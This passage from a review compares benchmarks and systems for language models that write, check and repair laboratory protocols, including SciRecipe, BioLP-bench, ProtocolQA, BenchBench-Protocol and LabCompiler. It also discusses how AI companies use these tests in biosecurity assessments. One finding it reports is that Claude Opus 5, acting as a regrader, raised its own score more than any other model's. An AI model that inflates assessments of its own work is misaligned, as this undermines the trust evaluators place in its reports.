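Sun and colleagues made Thoth by training a small general model, Qwen3-8B, on protocols, rather than having it search a collection when it answers. They collected over 23,000 protocols from sites including *Nature Protocols*, *Bio-protocol* and protocols.io, and kept about 12,000 as the basis of a dataset they call SciRecipe. They trained the model first on protocol text, then on worked exercises, and finally on writing protocols, using reinforcement learning.

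To make the reward possible, Thoth writes every step twice, first as a structured record and then as an ordinary sentence. The record for one step might have "incubate" as the action, "cells" as the object, and "37 °C, 10 minutes" as the parameters. A program can then compare the records with the reference:

reward = format × consistency × step scale × step semantics

The first term is 1 if the answer has the right format, and the second is 1 if its sentences agree with its records. Otherwise, each is 0. Step scale falls as the number of steps gets further from the number in the reference or the sentences become too long. Step semantics gives a bonus for the right order of actions, then adds credit for matching objects and half as much for matching parameters.

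This deals with order directly but is still lenient about quantities. If the order bonus is 1, step semantics can reach 2.5, and parameters contribute at most 0.5 of that. A protocol with every temperature and duration wrong could still earn four fifths of the full reward. Sun and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that researchers may accept small errors of detail when the experimental logic is sound. Partial credit is reasonable for a misjudged waiting time but not for a tenfold overdose of a drug.

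On SciRecipe-Eval, Thoth averaged 52.1, compared with 34.3 for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and 48.4 for ChatGPT-4o. Most of the improvement over Qwen3-8B is probably real, although five of the nine measures come from the same scheme as the reward used to train Thoth. The lead over ChatGPT-4o is less impressive, because Thoth had trained on protocols and exercises prepared much like the test's.

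Sun and colleagues also ran Thoth on BioProBench, where their warning about data leakage applies most strongly. SciRecipe and BioProBench draw on the same three large sources, and Thoth was trained partly on filling in parameters, ordering steps and correcting errors, tasks close to BioProBench's own. Thoth's training data could have included the original text of a test step, and ProAgent could find that text by searching. A high score from either system is therefore poor evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar protocol.

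### BioProAgent and laboratory machines

BioProAgent, a later system from the Peking University group, is easy to confuse with ProAgent. The group's leaderboard lists ProAgent's 85.08% on question answering under the name "Bioproagent". ProAgent answers questions about protocols and writes protocols as text, while BioProAgent also turns a protocol into commands for laboratory machines.

A language model drafts a protocol, and a second prompt checks it for problems such as missing controls. The model then converts the draft into code, and an ordinary program compares every operation with a register of 22 instruments' capabilities, such as a centrifuge's maximum speed. If the code breaks even one limit, the system follows fixed rules to block it and send it back for correction, and the language model can't overrule this check.

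In the *BioProAgent* abstract, Liu and colleagues report that 95.6% of the system's output complied with the hardware limits, compared with 21.0% for ReAct. The comparison is flattering, because Gemini 3 Flash, the model inside both systems, reached 99.6% when it wrote the code directly. BioProAgent's real advantage was in choosing parameter values. It got 61% of them right, compared with 29% for Gemini 3 Flash alone and 47% for the best of the other agents.

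Liu and colleagues ran these tests in simulation. They argue that the check makes unsafe commands very unlikely, provided the register covers every physical limit and the system identifies each device correctly. But a command can be safe for the machine and still ruin the experiment. If a protocol calls for spinning cells at 800 × g and the code sets 1,600 × g, the command will pass the check as long as the centrifuge can reach that force, and the cells may not survive.

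## BioPlanner, BioLP-bench and newer protocol tests

Researchers tested language models on protocols before BioProBench, though on a smaller scale. BioPlanner (2023) turns protocols into a kind of code to avoid comparing free text. In BioLP-bench (2024), a model has to find a mistake planted in a protocol. Two tests from 2026 use changes and errors that people made in real laboratory work.

### BioPlanner: protocols as code

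For *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 100 protocols from protocols.io, with an average of 12.5 steps each, and called the dataset BioProt. They used GPT-4 as a "teacher" to convert each protocol into pseudocode, which is laid out like a computer program but doesn't have to run. GPT-4 first defined about ten functions per protocol, each for one kind of action, and then rewrote the steps using only those functions. For the salt solution in the previous section, the result might look like this:

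```
weigh("sodium chloride", "9 g")
add_liquid("water", "800 ml")
stir(until="clear")
add_liquid("water", up_to="1 litre")
```

A program sent the pseudocode back to GPT-4 if it was invalid or had numbers without units. A laboratory scientist then checked every conversion line by line. Of the 100 conversions, 59 needed no edits, 24 needed changes to one to three lines, and 17 needed more. The most common error was a missing unit, which a competent scientist could usually fill in. The more serious errors were missing details of a difficult manipulation or missing buffer ingredients.

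In the test, a "student" model receives the protocol's title, a short description and the list of allowed functions, and has to rebuild the pseudocode. This turns writing a protocol into a series of multiple-choice questions, so a program can check whether the model chose the right functions and put them in the right order. A model that reversed the steps would lose points here, but not on BioProBench's step recall. A model can also lose points for swapping steps whose order doesn't matter, as in BioProBench's step ordering task.

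One task is to choose the next function in a partly finished protocol. GPT-4 got 70.6% right when the functions were listed in the order the teacher had defined them, but only 57.0% when O'Donoghue and colleagues shuffled the list. GPT-3.5's score fell from 65% to 36%. The teacher had defined the functions roughly in the order of use, so the unshuffled list gave away part of the answer, and the shuffled scores better reflect what the models knew.

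When GPT-4 had to rebuild a whole protocol from a shuffled list of functions, about 93% of its function calls were right, and it found 88% of the calls in the reference. The list contained only functions from that protocol, which made high scores easier to achieve. GPT-4 did much worse at putting the calls in order. O'Donoghue and colleagues measured this with the Levenshtein distance, the number of calls that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the answer into the reference. GPT-4 needed about seven such corrections for every ten calls in the reference.

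BioPlanner also mixed in functions from other protocols and asked GPT-4 to pick those the protocol needed. GPT-4's choices were right 49% of the time when the extra functions came from random protocols, and 33% when they came from similar ones. Some of the errors were harmless, such as choosing "Mix" over "MixSubstance". Still, GPT-4 chose functions well mainly when it was given only the right ones, and a scientist who wants a new protocol usually can't supply such a list.

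O'Donoghue and colleagues also tried a generated protocol in the laboratory. GPT-4 searched BioProt for related protocols and used their functions to write a new one for growing *E. coli* overnight and freezing it in glycerol at −80 °C. The researchers followed the instructions, thawed the cells an hour later and spread them on a plate, where they grew. The result is encouraging, but the procedure is routine and they ran it only once, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

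### BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA

Igor Ivanov published BioLP-bench in 2024. It gives a model a protocol with a critical mistake planted in it, and the model has to find the mistake and explain it in its own words. Another language model grades the answer, according to LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* page. A model that guesses will rarely be right, whereas in BioProBench's error test it would be right half the time.

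FutureHouse released a similar test with answer options, ProtocolQA, in July 2024 as one of eight categories in LAB-Bench. In a forum discussion of biology benchmarks, Ivanov and another participant compared scores on the two tests:

| | ProtocolQA (multiple choice) | BioLP-bench (open answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 79% | 38% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 48% | 7.1% |

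Ivanov found the results highly inconsistent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored similarly on ProtocolQA, but GPT-4o got more than twice as many answers right as Claude on BioLP-bench. Ivanov concluded that the tests may not measure what researchers think they do. The other participant replied that the human experts and o1-preview both scored about half as high on BioLP-bench as on ProtocolQA, so BioLP-bench might be harder.

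The second explanation seems enough to explain most of the table. ProtocolQA has only 135 questions, so a five-point gap between two models could easily be chance, and the true gap could be as large as the one on BioLP-bench. The answer options also make ProtocolQA easier, by more than guessing would explain. Even with only four options, someone who knew 38% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 54%, well short of 79%. The options probably also narrow down where to look, while in BioLP-bench the mistake could be anywhere in the protocol.

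The two groups of experts may not be comparable either. Ivanov used graduate students because money was short, while LAB-Bench used PhD-level scientists, and the groups may have had different amounts of time. More experienced scientists would probably have scored above 38% on BioLP-bench.

### Protocol tests as a measure of dual-use skill

Knowledge is "dual-use" if it can help with both legitimate research and weapons. A model that can explain why a virology experiment failed might help both a vaccine developer and a bioterrorist, so AI companies include protocol tests in their safety assessments.

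xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports BioLP-bench scores of 47% for the version sold to developers and 44% for the consumer version, both measured without safeguards. xAI calls this "superhuman" because the human baseline is 38.4%. Given who set that baseline, "better than graduate students" would be more accurate. xAI also notes that a high score means greater capability, but not necessarily greater risk. In response to Grok 4's overall biology results, it added filters against bioweapons-related requests to all its products.

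LLM Stats lists a self-reported score of 37% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later xAI model. The newer model is unlikely to actually be ten points worse at finding mistakes. A change in the prompt, settings or grading model could also cause such a drop, so small differences from the human baseline are weak evidence of a difference in ability.

xAI then moved to ProtocolQA. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has no BioLP-bench score. On multiple-choice ProtocolQA it gives 76% for Grok 4 and 79% for Grok 4.20, equal to the human baseline. The company warns that such baselines probably understate what specialists can do in their own field.

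For its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026), xAI removed the answer options, so the model had to name the most important mistake itself, much as in BioLP-bench. Grok 4.5 scored 87.0%. Removing the options should make the test harder, so the rise from 79% suggests real progress, unless the grading was lenient.

xAI now interprets the results differently too. In 2025 it grouped BioLP-bench with tests of knowledge relevant to weapons. In the Grok 4.5 card it treats ProtocolQA as a sign of general scientific competence that can trigger a review, and says the score isn't evidence that the model would help someone build a weapon.

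It is also uncertain how well a good score predicts performance at the bench. According to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, the best scores on ProtocolQA more than doubled, but most biology benchmarks still measure what models know more than what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners worked on a set of virology tasks in a real laboratory, some with language models and others with only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

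These percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could have detected only a large effect on completion. The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out that they helped to a useful degree, and models have improved since.

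### How BioProBench compares with the older tests

| | BioPlanner | BioLP-bench | BioProBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 100 protocols | Common laboratory protocols with planted mistakes | About 27,000 protocols and 556,171 instances |
| Main task | Rebuild a protocol from allowed functions | Find the critical mistake | Five kinds of exercise |
| Answer | Pseudocode | Free text | Mostly a choice, an order or a verdict; free text for protocols and reasoning |
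| Grading | Program | Language model | Program, plus a language model for explanations |
| Human baseline | None | 38%, graduate students | None in the main text |
| Laboratory check | One generated protocol | Not applicable, since models don't write protocols | None reported |

Liu and colleagues introduced BioProBench as the first large-scale, integrated benchmark with several protocol tasks. This is fair if the emphasis is on "large-scale", because BioPlanner already had several tasks, including predicting the next step, writing the whole protocol and choosing functions, but it had only 100 protocols. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which reviews scientific benchmarks and introduces a new test of AI agents, also presents BioProBench's contribution as its scale and its pairing of a benchmark with a corpus.

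BioProBench's 27,000 protocols are most useful for training models and for searching, as ProAgent does. They matter less for the accuracy of the scores, which depends more on how carefully people checked the much smaller test set. BioPlanner's scientist found something to edit in 41 of GPT-4's 100 conversions. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but the figure shows why a line-by-line check is worthwhile, and such checks are far easier with 100 protocols than with 27,000.

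BioLP-bench comes closer than BioProBench to what a scientist has to do with a faulty protocol, because nobody points to a suspicious step first. But BioProBench can measure false alarms, which a test made up entirely of faulty protocols cannot do, because half the steps in its error test are unaltered.

### BenchBench-Protocol: changes scientists made

Most of these tests use problems invented by a researcher or a model, but Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took the problems in *BenchBench-Protocol* from laboratory records. They work at Benchling, whose software scientists use to plan and record experiments. They compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks based on 96 protocols. At least two scientists with PhDs and three or more years of experience reviewed each task.

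A model receives a scientist's question and the published protocol, can search the internet, and answers in free text. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then grades the answer against a list of criteria drawn from the scientist's changes. Each criterion earns 0, 1 or 2 points and has a weight:

score = sum of (weight × points) / (2 × sum of weights)

If a task has two criteria, with weights 3 and 1, an answer that fully meets the first and misses the second scores 6/8, or 75%. Unlike a similarity score, this score doesn't penalise an answer for its wording or level of detail.

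Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the nine models, at 59.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.1% and Kimi K3 at 45.7%. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lowest, at 34.1%. Each score is an average over ten attempts per task. Counting only Claude Opus 5's best attempt at each task would raise its score to 75.3%, but a scientist would have to recognise the best answer without the criteria.

Refusals and answers in the wrong format scored zero, which affected 12% of GLM 5.2's attempts. Its published average was 36.9%, which put it in eighth place. Its average over valid answers alone was about 42%, which would put it roughly fifth.

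GPT-5.6 Terra, the original grader, was also one of the models tested, so Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks. They report no significant difference between the graders, but their own figures show one. The average score rose from 41.4% to 47.1%, and the confidence interval for the increase clearly excludes zero. Claude Opus 5 raised its own score by 10.6 points, more than it raised any other model's. Its lead is probably real, because GPT-5.6 Terra also ranked it first, but the exact percentages depend on the grader.

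Only 14 of the 149 tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure, though the name suggests a focus on rewriting protocols. More involve checking a plan (38), interpreting a result (35) or finding out why something failed (29). Models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse when the answer depended on an experienced scientist's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach.

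There is no human baseline, and Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks, so Claude Opus 5's 59% score doesn't show how often it would succeed at everyday adjustments. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes the changes as ones scientists made to get protocols to work in their own laboratories. That makes the criteria more realistic than invented ones, although another change might have worked as well.

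### LabCompiler: finding and repairing defects

In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a system that repairs a faulty protocol before turning it into instructions for people and machines. To test it, they made 2,000 altered protocols, each with one defect. They also collected 259 protocols with real errors from teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, and had experts correct them.

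They contrast this test with LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions and BioProBench's separate tasks for spotting errors and ordering steps. In their test, a system gets a whole protocol and must identify the type of defect, then repair it without damaging the rest. Two language models grade each repair as failed, partial or complete, and scores run from 0 to 100. The table gives the repair scores on the altered protocols.

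| System | Deleted step | Vague instruction | Wrong value or reagent | Conflicting steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3 | 23.7 | 35.0 | 47.7 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9 | 25.3 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 45.4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.3 | 30.5 | 59.8 | 57.4 | 46.8 |
| LabCompiler without memory | 39.1 | 30.6 | 54.0 | 64.0 | 46.9 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 44.4 | 35.3 | 63.9 | 72.4 | 54.0 |

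LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its 11-point gain over that model is due to its repeated cycle of diagnosis, repair and checking. Without memory, LabCompiler scored level with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its clear lead came from the memory, a store of troubleshooting advice built from 400 other altered protocols.

Recognising a defect was often easier than repairing it. Claude Opus 5 identified 78% of the deleted steps as missing, but its repair score for them was 39. BioProBench's scored error test wouldn't show this gap because it checks only the verdict.

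The low scores for vague instructions are partly due to the test's design. In one example, "add 500 µl" of a salt solution becomes "add an appropriate amount of buffer", and a reader may be unable to work out the original number, as with some of BioProBench's missing values. Li and colleagues designed LabCompiler to leave such gaps for a person to clarify, as a careful technician would. But a repair that leaves the defect unresolved scores 0, so the test can penalise a system for sensibly asking.

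The memory might have helped mainly because its 400 examples had the same four types of artificial defect as the test. The iGEM protocols help test this, because their errors were not planted and Li and colleagues kept these protocols out of the memory. On the iGEM protocols, the memory raised LabCompiler's repair score from 45.8 to 55.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone scored 39.5. A model is also less likely to have memorised the answers, since the students published the version with the mistake.

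Li and colleagues haven't tested the repaired protocols in a laboratory. Because every protocol in the test has a defect, the scores also don't measure how often LabCompiler would make unnecessary changes to a sound one.
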